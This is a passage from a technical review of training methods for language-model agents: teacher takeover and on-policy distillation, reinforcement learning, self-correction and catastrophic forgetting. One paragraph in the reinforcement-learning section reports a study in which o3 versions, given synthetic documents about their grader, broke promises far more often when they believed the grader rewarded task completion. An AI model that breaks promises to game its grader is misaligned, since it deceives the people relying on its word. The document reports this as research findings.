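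The types of failure changed too. Claude Opus 4.7, a language model from Anthropic, sorted the 4B students' failed runs by cause. Imitation alone raised the submission rate from 52% to 98%, and turn mixing mainly improved what the student submitted. Based on Claude's percentages, about 71 of the imitation student's patches failed because of syntax or runtime errors, compared with about 52 for turn mixing. The student-first scheme edited the wrong file least often, in about 53 patches compared with 83 for imitation. The paper also reports that 44% of the on-policy distillation student's runs without a submission got stuck in loops, compared with 23% for turn mixing, but these groups contain only about seven and ten runs, so the difference means very little.

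### When the expert finishes the job

In an earlier study of software agents, *Imitation Learning for Multi-turn LM Agents via On-policy Expert Corrections*, Lauffer, Deng and colleagues (2025) used a student-first scheme with a different kind of training data. The expert takes over at a random turn between 0 and 30 and isn't told that another model did the earlier work. Training uses only the expert's turns, and only from runs whose final patch passes the tests. The student's states before the takeover get no labels, but the expert carries out its corrections, so the tests can check whether they led to a working patch. That isn't possible for labels that are never carried out.

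In one run, the student spent 29 turns failing to find the bug. The expert then found it, wrote a patch, tested it and solved the task. Because the expert continues from the student's whole history, the run shows how to recover from a long unproductive search.

The larger student, with 32 billion parameters, solved 31.2% of SWE-bench Verified after training on 2,000 runs by the expert, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Further training on 3,000 full expert runs raised this to 36.0%, while 2,000 expert runs plus 961 corrected ones raised it to 40.0%. The 4-point gap between them amounts to 20 of the 500 tasks. Because the amounts of data are almost equal, this comparison is cleaner than most in this area. A 7-billion-parameter student, with a 32-billion-parameter open model as its expert, improved from 13.3% to 17% on SWE-bench Lite, a related test.

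What training left out mattered a lot. When the 32B student also trained on its own turns from the corrected runs, its score fell from 40.0% to 31.8%, which wiped out nearly all the gain. For the 7B student this made no difference. Some successful runs were also bad examples. Lauffer and colleagues removed runs that had passed the tests but in which the agent repeated the same action three times in a row or read files 20 times in a row. Fewer than 4% of the runs in the 32B experiment were like this, but keeping them lowered the score by 3.6 points.

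When should the expert take over? Lauffer and colleagues made three equal sets of corrected runs and mixed each with the same number of expert runs:

| Takeover | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|
| Turns 0–6 | 31.0% |
| Turns 7–15 | 32.4% |
| Turns 16–30 | 32.6% |

They conclude that later takeovers help more, but results across the sets differ by at most eight tasks, and training on the first set did not improve the student. The sets may also contain different kinds of tasks, since a run can only have a late takeover if the student hasn't finished by then. A separate measurement gives some reason to expect an effect. On ten tasks, they converted the students' and expert's histories into numerical representations and compared them turn by turn. The two were closest around turn 10, moved apart quickly until turn 30, and kept separating after that. A takeover at turn 3 would therefore add few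 states that the expert's own runs don't already cover.

### A falling share, or a share that follows the student

Neither software study tested withdrawing the teacher completely. Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026) did so in *On-Policy Distillation with Curriculum Turn-level Guidance for Multi-turn Agents*, using shorter text-based tasks: household chores (ALFWorld), online shopping (WebShop) and simple science experiments (ScienceWorld). Their method, Guided-OPD, randomly mixes student and teacher turns, training with on-policy distillation on the student's turns and forward KL on the teacher's. The teacher's share of turns falls from 100% to zero over the first four fifths of training, and the student acts alone for the rest.

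For a 1.7-billion-parameter student, they compared several schedules:

| Teacher's share of turns | Average success rate |
|---|---|
| None (plain on-policy distillation) | 16.1% |
| 25% throughout | 16.1% |
| 50% throughout | 15.6% |
| 75% throughout | 14.8% |
| 100% to 0, falling fastest at the start | 15.8% |
| 100% to 0, in a straight line | 17.0% |
| 100% to 0, falling fastest in the middle | 19.9% |

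Giving the teacher a constant share of control was no better than leaving the teacher out. As that share rose from 25% to 75%, the student earned more partial credit but finished fewer tasks. Li, Zheng and colleagues attribute this to the student learning to copy intermediate steps but getting too little practice at recovering alone.

The straight line and the curve in the last two rows never differ by more than 11 percentage points in the teacher's share, yet their success rates differ by almost three points. Such a small change in the schedule shouldn't matter that much, so some of the difference is probably noise. The table is better evidence for reducing the teacher's share over time than for any particular schedule for doing so.

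It is also hard to reconcile with the software results, where turn mixing did well although the teacher always took at least 60% of the turns. One possible reason is that the software student learned the teacher's full action in every state, including states where the student itself had acted. Another is that repairing software takes longer, so a student acting alone has more time to go wrong. Nobody has shown whether lowering the teacher's share to 30% or zero in the last rounds would have worked better.

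A schedule fixed in advance takes no account of how fast the student learns. Liu, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Stochastic Teacher Intervention for Agentic On-Policy Distillation*, let the disagreement between the models set the share instead. The student proposes a turn, and the computer calculates

$$s = \text{average over tokens of } (r - 1 - \ln r), \qquad P(\text{takeover}) = \frac{s}{1+s}$$

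where $r$ is the teacher's probability for a token divided by the student's. If the two agree on every token, $s$ is 0 and the student always acts. A token to which the student gives 50% and the teacher 5% contributes about 1.4. An average of 1 means a takeover half the time. In a takeover, the system throws away the student's proposal and the teacher writes the whole turn.

In one early run, the student had to put an apple in a microwave and tried five times to use the microwave without first walking up to it. The teacher took over, walked there and opened the door. When the same task came up much later in training, the student did this by itself, and the disagreement on those two turns had fallen from about 0.85 to between 0.23 and 0.29.

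The paper also traces a late run of 21 turns without a takeover. Its scores range from 0.16 to 0.52, and even if every turn had the lowest score, a run that long would avoid a takeover only about 4% of the time. The run therefore shows that the student can finish alone, but not that the teacher had stopped intervening. The comparison with other methods at an equal number of takeovers is better evidence. A 1.7-billion-parameter student did 4.2 points better on average with this method than with the best alternative. Replacing the probability with a fixed threshold made the results worse at all three thresholds tried.

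Other methods adapt the handover in different ways. *UOPD* (2026) lets the teacher take over when it is uncertain about the student's action. *Dense Is Not Enough* (2026) lengthens the student's runs at a pace that depends on how well the student is doing, and in one experiment that pace slowed markedly around step 100. In two simpler methods, the teacher never acts. *TCOD* (2026) starts with short runs and lengthens them on a schedule. *Are Full Rollouts Necessary for On-Policy Distillation?* (2026) does the same with long responses, so the early stages also take less compute.

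### Are the late states really hopeless?

Most of these methods assume that the teacher's advice gets worse as the student drifts. The usual evidence is that the teacher assigns lower probabilities to the student's later turns, as both *TCOD* and Li, Zheng and colleagues report. *ATOD* (2026) reports the opposite, with a larger gap between teacher and student in early turns. A low probability shows that the teacher would have done something else, but the teacher may still know how to continue.

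Zhao and Yu (2026), in *Capable Teacher, Myopic Scorer*, tested this by letting the teacher continue. They took untrained students' runs, picked the turns with the strongest disagreement, and had the teacher finish eight times from each. For a 4-billion-parameter student and a 9-billion-parameter teacher, the results from turn five onwards were:

| Environment | Student finishes | Teacher takes over | Teacher from the start |
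|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 39.9% | 44.2% | 63.1% |
| WebShop | 6.1% | 10.2% | 33.5% |
| ScienceWorld | 18.6% | 27.5% | 32.0% |

Zhao and Yu emphasise that the teacher does better than the student from the same states, so the student hasn't drifted too far for the teacher to help. But the last column, which comes from their separate test tasks, suggests that the teacher does much worse after a bad start, especially in the shop. Part of that drop must come from selection, since runs still going after five turns tend to be the harder ones. The late states are clearly worse than a fresh start, but the teacher can still succeed from many of them. The software data show a similar pattern. On tasks that language models were known to be able to solve, Claude finished 62% of the runs that Lauffer's 32B student had begun, while the student alone solved 36%.

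Zhao and Yu trace the problem to how the teacher scores actions. An agent may search one more drawer "just in case", and the teacher scores this well because it is reasonable on its own. But each search uses one of the run's 30 turns (15 in the shop). They therefore show the teacher one of its own successful endings while it scores the student's run. They train a copy of the teacher to give the same scores without seeing the ending, then use that copy as the teacher in ordinary on-policy distillation.

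They compared this with three methods that control the student's runs: Guided-OPD, TCOD, and FutureBridge, in which the teacher writes a short stretch and the system checks how the student continues from it. Averaged over the three environments, the success rates were:

| Training | 2B student, 9B teacher | 4B student, 9B teacher | 4B student, 30B teacher | 8B student, 30B teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
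| None | 11.9% | 35.0% | 18.3% | 31.5% |
| Plain on-policy distillation | 39.1% | 45.0% | 34.6% | 33.9% |
| TCOD | 41.3% | 41.8% | 34.6% | 35.7% |
| Guided-OPD | 41.7% | 43.1% | 33.3% | 34.1% |
| FutureBridge | 37.4% | 41.0% | 31.5% | 34.6% |
| Repaired scores | 57.9% | 61.9% | 42.9% | 45.2% |

Here the handover methods barely improved on plain on-policy distillation and sometimes did worse. Guided-OPD and TCOD did help the weakest student a little, which fits the idea that steering matters most when the student starts out weak. Li, Zheng and colleagues found much larger benefits, as did Liu, Luo and colleagues, but several of the students in those two studies were smaller. Zhao and Yu also put a worked example in every prompt, which may have given their students a better start. Each paper's method performs best in that paper's experiments, so a comparison by a group with no method of its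 own would be valuable.

Their explanation may also apply to the software results. On-policy distillation scores what the student did, while turn mixing trains the student on what the teacher would do instead. If the teacher would stop searching and make the edit, the label contains the edit. The advantage of turn mixing would then come from the kind of feedback rather than from who controls the run. Li, Qiang and colleagues changed both at once. Training a student that acts alone but learns from the teacher's actions would separate the two effects.

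### What the teacher's help costs

Having the teacher carry out fewer actions doesn't necessarily reduce the number of teacher calls. In both schemes from Li, Qiang and colleagues, the teacher writes an action for every state, so a 40-turn run needs 40 teacher responses whether the teacher carries out all of them or none. Lowering the teacher's share changes which states the student learns from, and the student has to generate responses too. If the teacher instead takes over after 15 turns, as it might in Lauffer and colleagues' method, it writes only 25 responses, but the run is wasted if the student submits before the takeover or the final patch fails.

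Plain on-policy distillation takes much less computation per run because the teacher only scores text, but it requires the teacher's token probabilities, which many commercial models don't provide. Liu, Luo and colleagues' takeover rule also requires these probabilities. Labels and takeovers themselves need only the teacher's text, so Claude could serve as the expert. Zhao and Yu's repaired scores require up to 19,200 teacher takeovers before the student's training begins, as well as an environment that can return to any earlier state.

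The option that takes the least compute comes from Liao and colleagues, who reuse the teacher's recorded runs. The student reads a recorded history up to some turn and writes that turn, which the teacher then scores. Training never executes the student's action, so it needs no tool calls, and each rollout is at least four times as fast as in ordinary on-policy distillation. The later the turn, the less likely the student would be to have followed the teacher that far, so training picks turn $t$ with a probability proportional to $\kappa^t$. With $\kappa = 0.8$, the fifth turn comes up about 41% as often as the first.

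Replay beat ordinary on-policy distillation on mathematics problems with a Python tool when the student was much weaker than the teacher, and it did about as well on search tasks. But the student never sees the result of its own wrong action, so it can learn to avoid a mistake, though not to recover from one. Replay takes fewer resources than shared runs, so it could be a first stage for a weak student, with shared runs saved for when the student can get far enough alone to make mistakes worth correcting.

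## How does reinforcement learning on self-generated data correct drift?

The agents in the previous section had a stronger model to label, score or take over their runs. When there is no such teacher, a program may still be able to check the result, for instance by comparing the final answer with a known one or by running tests, and reinforcement learning can work with that check alone. As in adversarial imitation, the learner has to learn to recover from mistakes by trial and error, but its reward comes from the result instead of a comparison with an expert.

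### Credit for a repaired mistake

The basic method, the *policy gradient*, moves the policy's parameters $\theta$ in the direction

$$\nabla_\theta\, \mathbb{E}_{\text{learner}}[r] = \mathbb{E}_{\text{learner}}\left[\hat{A} \sum_{t=1}^{T} \nabla_\theta \ln \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\right]$$

where $r$ is the reward for the whole rollout. If only the final result has a score, every action in the rollout gets the same advantage, $\hat{A}$. Many language model projects use a version named Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), in which the model answers each question several times. The advantage of answer $i$ out of $G$ is

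$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \ldots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \ldots, r_G)}$$

Suppose a model tries to solve the same equation four times and often makes a sign error in the first line:

| Attempt | First line | What follows | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | correct | finishes correctly | 1 | +1 |
| 2 | sign error | corrects the sign, finishes correctly | 1 | +1 |
| 3 | sign error | carries on, wrong answer | 0 | −1 |
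| 4 | sign error | carries on, wrong answer | 0 | −1 |

The sign error occurs in one successful attempt, attempt 2, and in two failed ones, so training makes it less likely. Correcting the error has an advantage of +1, while continuing without correcting it has an advantage of −1 in both failed attempts, so training also makes the model more likely to correct a sign error when it makes one. Nobody had to mark the error or show the model how to fix it.

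If these attempts are typical, the model makes the error with probability $p = 3/4$ and then corrects it with probability $q = 1/3$, so it succeeds with probability $1 - p(1-q)$, or 50%. One update (a step of size 2 on the log-odds of each choice) lowers $p$ to 65% and raises $q$ to 49%, which brings the chance of success to 67%.

The error lowers the expected reward by $1-q$, the chance that the model fails to repair it. If the model repaired every sign error, making them would not lower its reward, so training would stop discouraging them unless the reward also depended on time. A model that rarely makes the error also gets little training in repairing it.

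With a policy gradient, the learner finishes the runs it starts, whereas in AggreVaTe the expert finishes them. In the earlier example of two roads, the short road between cliffs therefore scores low as long as the learner keeps falling off it. If the learner also tries the longer, safer road, it learns to prefer that one.

Reinforcement learning corrects the policy towards whatever earns reward, whether or not an expert would do the same. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) used synthetic documents to change what versions of OpenAI's o3 model, trained without safety training, believed about their grader. A late version broke a promise 87% of the time when the documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task, and 9% of the time when they described one that rewards honesty. For an earlier version, the rates were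 40% and 24%.

### When nothing succeeds

If all four attempts fail or all four succeed, every reward equals the average, so GRPO has nothing to reinforce. Li and colleagues list this among the drawbacks of reinforcement learning for software agents, and it gets worse on long tasks. A model that gets each of 20 steps right 80% of the time, and never recovers from a mistake, finishes about 1.2% of its runs. A group of eight attempts has about a 9% chance of containing a success. With 50 steps, the model finishes about one run in 70,000.

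Recovery has the same problem on a smaller scale. If $q$ is zero, the model never corrects a sign error, so training has no corrections to reinforce.

Reinforcement learning usually starts from a model that has already learned from demonstrations. In *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (2025), Chu, Zhai and colleagues found that they needed supervised fine-tuning first to make the model's output format stable enough for reinforcement learning to work. *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners* (2025) concludes that a model's existing habits also help cause its improvement. Qwen-2.5-3B, which already tended to check its work and go back when stuck, improved far more than Llama-3.2-3B on Countdown, a number puzzle.

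A separate fine-tuning stage isn't always necessary. *On the Emergence of Thinking in LLMs I* (2025) gives examples of checking, backtracking and self-correction from a Llama model trained by reinforcement learning alone. But training started from the "Instruct" version, which had already learned to follow instructions, so the examples don't show that these habits can develop without that earlier training.

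### Training on one's own successes

A simpler method is to sample answers from the model, keep the correct ones, fine-tune the model on them and repeat. This is a form of *expert iteration*, and STaR (Self-Taught Reasoner) is a well-known version. *Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2025) describes STaR as approximately on-policy reinforcement learning. In the example above, STaR would train on attempts 1 and 2 and discard the others.

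Training only on the successful attempts still makes failures less likely, because the probabilities of all possible answers add up to 1, so raising the probability of successful answers lowers the total for the rest. For a single update on fresh rollouts, subtracting the average reward changes how noisy the update is but not its expected direction. In the example, attempts 1 and 2 alone give an update in the same direction as all four.

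The difference appears when the model trains on the same answers for a long time. A model that fitted attempts 1 and 2 perfectly would learn both the sign error and its correction, so it would make the error half the time and always correct it.

*Reflective Recovery* (2026) avoids this by leaving the mistake out of the loss. The method takes the start of a solution in which the model went wrong, $y_{<t}$, and trains only on a newly sampled continuation, $\tilde{y}$, that recovers from it:

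$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\sum_{j=1}^{m} \ln \pi_\theta(\tilde{y}_j \mid x, y_{<t}, \tilde{y}_{<j})$$

The model still reads its own mistake, so it learns what to do next, but training doesn't make the mistake more likely. Lauffer and colleagues left out the student's turns in their corrected software runs for the same reason.

### Do models learn to correct themselves?

Language models trained mostly on finished texts have a weakness similar to that of the car whose training data never showed the edge of the road. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) compares how models react to the same error in a user's text and in their own output. The models often corrected the user's error but not their own, with an average "blind spot" of 64.5%. *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation* (2026) reports that adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot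 by 89.3%, so the models could often correct the error but didn't start to without a prompt.

*SCoRe*, a method from *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning* (2024), trains a model to answer a mathematics problem and then improve its answer. After training, the model corrected 14.5% of its wrong answers on the second attempt, up from 9.5%. It improved more at leaving right answers alone, changing only 1.4% of them to wrong ones, down from 15.8%.

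For programming, the paper includes a baseline trained by supervised fine-tuning on pairs of first and second attempts. It was nearly as good as SCoRe at repairing a fixed set of faulty programs, but worse than the untrained model at correcting its own programs. This is covariate shift again, since the errors in the training pairs weren't the ones the fine-tuned model made.

A higher success rate doesn't show that a model recovers better from errors, because it may just make fewer of them. *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (2026) tests recovery separately. It collects 191 unfinished runs in which an agent has just made a faulty tool call, about half from the original model and half from the version trained by reinforcement learning, and has both models take the next action in every run. The trained model corrected the call in 41.4% of cases and the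 original in 27.2%, so training improved recovery, though the trained model still failed in most cases.

*BODHI* (2026) tests about 2,500 dead ends, in which a model can reach the goal only by undoing its last move. A distilled version of Qwen3-8B gave undoing the move a probability of zero in 2,422 of them. Reinforcement learning reduced that number to 1,824, which is still nearly three quarters of the dead ends. More sampling from those states would not have produced a success to reinforce.

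### States, actions and weights

Reinforcement learning differs from fine-tuning on demonstrations in several ways at once, so a better result doesn't show which difference was responsible. In *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents*, Li and colleagues write the common methods as versions of one objective, here without an optional penalty:

$$\max_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{s \sim p_s,\; a \sim p_a}\left[ w(s,a) \ln \pi_\theta(a \mid s) \right]$$

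The methods differ in who produces the states ($p_s$), who chooses the actions to learn from ($p_a$), and how much weight each action gets ($w$). Training on one's own successes fits the same scheme:

| Method | States | Actions | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on demonstrations | expert's | expert's | 1 |
| DAgger, with mixing | learner's and expert's | expert's | 1 |
| On-policy distillation | learner's | learner's | log of teacher's probability over student's |
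| Reinforcement learning | learner's | learner's | advantage |
| Own successes | learner's | learner's | 1 for a success, 0 for a failure |

An ideal experiment would change one column and keep the others fixed. The previous section's comparison of imitation with turn mixing comes close, because both methods train on the teacher's actions with equal weight, but they also filtered their runs differently.

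For single answers, the first two columns are hard to separate because whoever writes the answer supplies both the states and the actions. Most of the experiments below therefore show the effect of training on the model's own answers rather than the effect of the states alone.

### What happens when the rules change?

Chu and colleagues trained a model that reads text and images on a navigation task and a card game in which it had to combine four numbers to make 24. In the card game, the jack, queen and king all counted as 10 during training. In the test they counted as 11, 12 and 13, and the prompt included the new rule. In the navigation task, the model learned to answer with compass directions and then had to use "left" and "right" in the test.

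| Text version of the task, new rules | Before | More fine-tuning | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card game, games solved | 11.5% | 3.4% | 15.0% |
| Navigation, correct steps | 80.8% | 1.3% | 91.8% |

The slogan in the paper's title comes from results like these, but a fall from 80.8% to 1.3% seems too large to be just a failure to learn something new. In *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025) reproduced the effect on the card game and on Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle. To find the cause, they built "fake" environments whose prompts contained the new rules while the scoring still followed the old ones. The fine-tuned models usually did about as well there as on their original task. They could still solve the puzzles, but they had learned to ignore the instructions, which had been the same in every training example.

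Lin and colleagues remedied this by varying the instructions. In each Sokoban training example, they replaced "up", "down", "left" and "right" with random words and explained the words in the prompt. Fine-tuned models then handled new commands much better. Adding worked reasoning to the demonstrations also helped with harder puzzles, and combining the two changes matched or beat reinforcement learning on these two tasks.

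So the failure came largely from the data, not the loss. Reinforcement learning may still have been necessary, because the worked reasoning came from a model that Lin and colleagues had first trained on each task by reinforcement learning.

A more recent objection is that reinforcement learning typically gets more data in these comparisons, with eight attempts at each question, while fine-tuning gets one correct answer. Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics and tested it on 12 other kinds of reasoning task. Reinforcement learning raised its average score from 33.8 to 43.8. Fine-tuning did worse with one correct answer per question, but nearly matched reinforcement learning when given about 39,000 correct answers, as many as reinforcement learning had produced. When about 98,000 *incorrect* answers were added, to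 match the total number of attempts, the two methods scored the same.

Hou and colleagues suggest that copying wrong answers helps because these answers still contain correct intermediate steps. They also found that larger datasets include more of the rare methods for solving a problem, and that models trained on these datasets use those methods more often on other tasks.

The source of the answers mattered too. Answers from the model trained with reinforcement learning were better training data than answers from Qwen3-14B, a stronger model. Fine-tuning on a mixture of 90% answers from the first model and 10% from Qwen3-14B gave the best result, better than reinforcement learning itself. This shows that fine-tuning can generalise as well as reinforcement learning, but here it needed reinforcement learning to produce most of its training data.

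The scores may also partly reflect formatting. On MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test with up to ten options per question, the original model scored 9.2%, the one trained by reinforcement learning 45.7%, and one fine-tuned on answers from Qwen3-14B 1.1%. Guessing should give about 10%, so a score of 1.1% probably means the scoring program couldn't find most of the model's answers. That test alone accounts for 3.7 points of the difference between the last two models' average scores.

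*Reinforcement Learning Can Be Recovered From Its Own Rollouts* (2026) saves the answers from a reinforcement learning run and trains a fresh copy of the original model on them by maximum likelihood, in the order they were generated. On the MATH-500 test, the copy's final distance from the reinforcement-trained model was 0.004 by the paper's measure, compared with 0.079 for the untrained model. A learner can therefore get nearly the same result from saved answers without running reinforcement learning again, although the original run needed a reward to produce better answers over time. Replaying the answers in order probably keeps each batch close to what the copy would write at that stage, so the data are nearly on-policy for the copy as well.

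### Why does training on one's own answers cause less forgetting?

Training a model on a new task can damage its existing skills, a problem called *catastrophic forgetting*. The evidence for training on the model's own answers is stronger for this problem. Chen and colleagues trained four Llama and Qwen models on one task at a time and measured how much their performance dropped on others. The table gives the results for Llama 3.1 8B in percentage points. REINFORCE is a basic policy gradient method that doesn't compare answers within a group.

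| Trained on | Fine-tuning: gain | loss elsewhere | REINFORCE: gain | loss elsewhere | GRPO: gain | loss elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Following instructions | 25.2 | 27.8 | 17.8 | 7.7 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| General knowledge | 11.1 | 38.5 | 8.6 | −0.1 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| Countdown puzzles | 25.5 | 36.4 | 7.5 | −0.8 | 60.4 | −0.5 |

Models trained with REINFORCE learned less than those trained with GRPO but forgot only slightly more, so the way GRPO calculates advantages can't be the main protection against forgetting. Reinforcement learning often includes a penalty for moving away from the original model, but leaving it out also made little difference, except for the Llama models on instruction following.

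*RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) tested the weights more directly by comparing four methods on science questions: GRPO, training only on the model's own correct answers, ordinary fine-tuning, and training on other models' right and wrong answers. The two methods that used the model's own answers caused little forgetting, with or without negative examples. The other two caused more, and negative examples didn't reduce it. Forgetting therefore depended more on whose answers the model learned from than on how training weighted them.

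Chen and colleagues found that models still forgot a lot when fine-tuned on correct answers that the original model had written before training began. There was little or no forgetting when the current model wrote new answers at the start of each pass through the data, which takes much less computation than generating them at every step.

Shenfeld and colleagues explain the effect by how far the model moves. Many different policies can solve a task, and on-policy training tends to find one close to where it started. In the four attempts at the equation, the model succeeds directly 25% of the time, succeeds after a correction 25% of the time, and fails 50% of the time. Keeping only its successes gives a target made up of half direct successes and half corrected ones, at a KL divergence of $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$ from the original model. A demonstrator who never makes the error gives a target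 that also always succeeds but is twice as far away, at $\ln 4 \approx 1.39$. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that filtering a model's own answers in this way gives the closest distribution that always succeeds, and that under certain conditions policy gradients converge to the closest successful policy the model can represent.

They also report that the KL divergence between the original and the trained model, measured on the new task, predicts forgetting. It explained 96% of the variation in forgetting across methods on a small problem with images of digits, and 71% with language models. The digits problem was simple enough for them to calculate which perfect set of labels was closest to the original model. Ordinary fine-tuning on those labels caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning. So a learner doesn't need to generate its own data to limit forgetting, but doing so is an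 easy way to get a target close to the original model when nobody can calculate one.

Other results don't fit this explanation as well. Under Shenfeld and colleagues' theorem, the original model's correct answers are the closest possible target, yet Chen and colleagues found that fine-tuning on them caused severe forgetting, possibly because a model trained repeatedly on a fixed set of texts starts to fit those particular texts and moves well past the distribution they came from. Chen and colleagues also report that the link between KL divergence and forgetting doesn't always hold in their experiments. *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026) found that larger divergence correlated with more forgetting on one dataset but often with less on another, though each correlation rests on only six models.

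Nor does on-policy training prevent forgetting altogether. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*, suspected that earlier tests were too easy, because the models might have seen similar material before. They trained Qwen3-VL-4B, a model that reads images, on five recent tasks in a row, from medical questions to navigation. The table shows its average accuracy on each task just after learning it and at the end of the sequence:

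| Training | Just after each task | After all five |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 62.8% | 40.3% |
| GRPO | 59.3% | 48.5% |
| GSPO (a variant of GRPO) | 70.1% | 55.9% |
| GSPO with protected parameters | 69.7% | 67.3% |

Reinforcement learning caused about half as much forgetting as fine-tuning, but still a lot. Luo and colleagues think the usual penalty for moving away from the earlier model fails because training applies it to questions from the new task, while forgetting happens on questions from earlier tasks. This is another mismatch between the states used in training and those that matter later. Their remedy, in the last row, limits changes to the parameters that moved most during earlier tasks.

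Some comparisons may also be unfair to fine-tuning. The theory in *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) gives reinforcement learning a target that explicitly includes the old behaviour, while the target for fine-tuning contains only the new task. *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (2026) points out that such a comparison depends on the targets as well as the methods. *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) found that fine-tuning can retain old skills if its loss includes some old data. Using the model's own answers has the greatest advantage when old data isn't available.

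### Can practice help if it adds no information?

A checker that has the right answers gives the learner information it may not have had. But in many projects the reward comes from a second model, which learned from the same data that the policy could have used directly. In *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) ask why reinforcement learning with such a reward should help at all, given that processing data can't add information and the policy's own samples contain no new human judgements.

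They make this precise for preference data, in which people choose the better of two answers. A reward model, $r$, predicts that answer $y_1$ beats $y_2$ with probability $\sigma(r(y_1) - r(y_2))$, where $\sigma$ is the logistic function. Reinforcement learning then maximises the reward plus a bonus for randomness, which ideally leads to a policy that gives each answer a probability proportional to $e^{r(y)}$. Now suppose that each possible reward model corresponds to a policy $\pi'$ in this way:

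$$r(y) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \ln \pi'(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) = \ln \pi'(y \mid x)$$

Then $e^{r(y)}$ is $\pi'(y \mid x)$, and reinforcement learning returns $\pi'$. Fitting $\pi'$ to the preferences directly would have given the same policy without training on self-generated data.

Swamy and colleagues prove a similar result for demonstrations, showing that a simple version of self-play fine-tuning (SPIN) makes on average exactly the same updates as ordinary fine-tuning. The part of the update that uses the model's own answers averages to zero because the probabilities of all possible answers always add up to 1.

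On-policy training helped when Swamy and colleagues trained models to summarise online posts with *direct preference optimisation* (DPO), which fits a policy to preferences without a separate reward model. In the on-policy version, the model wrote 25 summaries of each post, a reward model ranked them, and DPO trained on the best and worst. The off-policy version used the same optimiser, settings and original human data, but its summaries won clearly less often when GPT-4o judged them. When the researchers varied the amount of preference data, the gap in win rate stayed at about 10 to 12 percentage points.

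Researchers considered several explanations. More on-policy data might make the optimisation easier, but nearly tripling the number of prompts barely helped. Reward models might benefit from more varied data, but the gap remained when all the data came from one policy. Reward models did generalise better than policies, but that result itself needs explaining.

One proposed explanation for why reinforcement learning helps is that checking is often easier than generating. A few successful routes through a maze may be enough to learn that a good route reaches the exit without going through walls, but a policy must specify which way to turn in every cell. If training finds simple reward models more easily than complicated ones, reinforcement learning only has to consider policies that are best for some simple reward, while fitting the policy directly means searching through all policies.

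This explanation predicts that on-policy training should stop helping when checking an output is no easier than writing it. Swamy and colleagues tested two such cases. With two-word summaries, on-policy training improved the win rate by only about 1%. When they scored full-length summaries by how many words each shared, in order, with a reference summary, on-policy training gave no improvement. Checking is no easier than writing in this second case because a checker has to encode the reference, and a model that encodes the reference can output it.

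Neither test is decisive. In the first, a two-word summary also leaves almost no room for errors to compound, so drift would produce the same result. The second test keeps the summaries long, so its result is evidence that drift isn't the whole explanation. But a score that depends on hidden reference texts may also be hard for a reward model to learn, and training against a poor reward model wouldn't help whichever explanation is right.

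Swamy and colleagues doubt that recovery from mistakes explains much for language models, because a model can't delete what it has written. The objection is fair for summaries, where a bad sentence stays in the final text. It is weaker for mathematics or software, where only the result counts and the model can write a correction or undo an edit, as the experiments on self-correction show.

For those tasks, the two explanations complement each other, as they do for the lane car trained with GAIL. The rule that a car belongs in the lane is simple and still applies where the expert never went, and the car learns through practice how to steer there.
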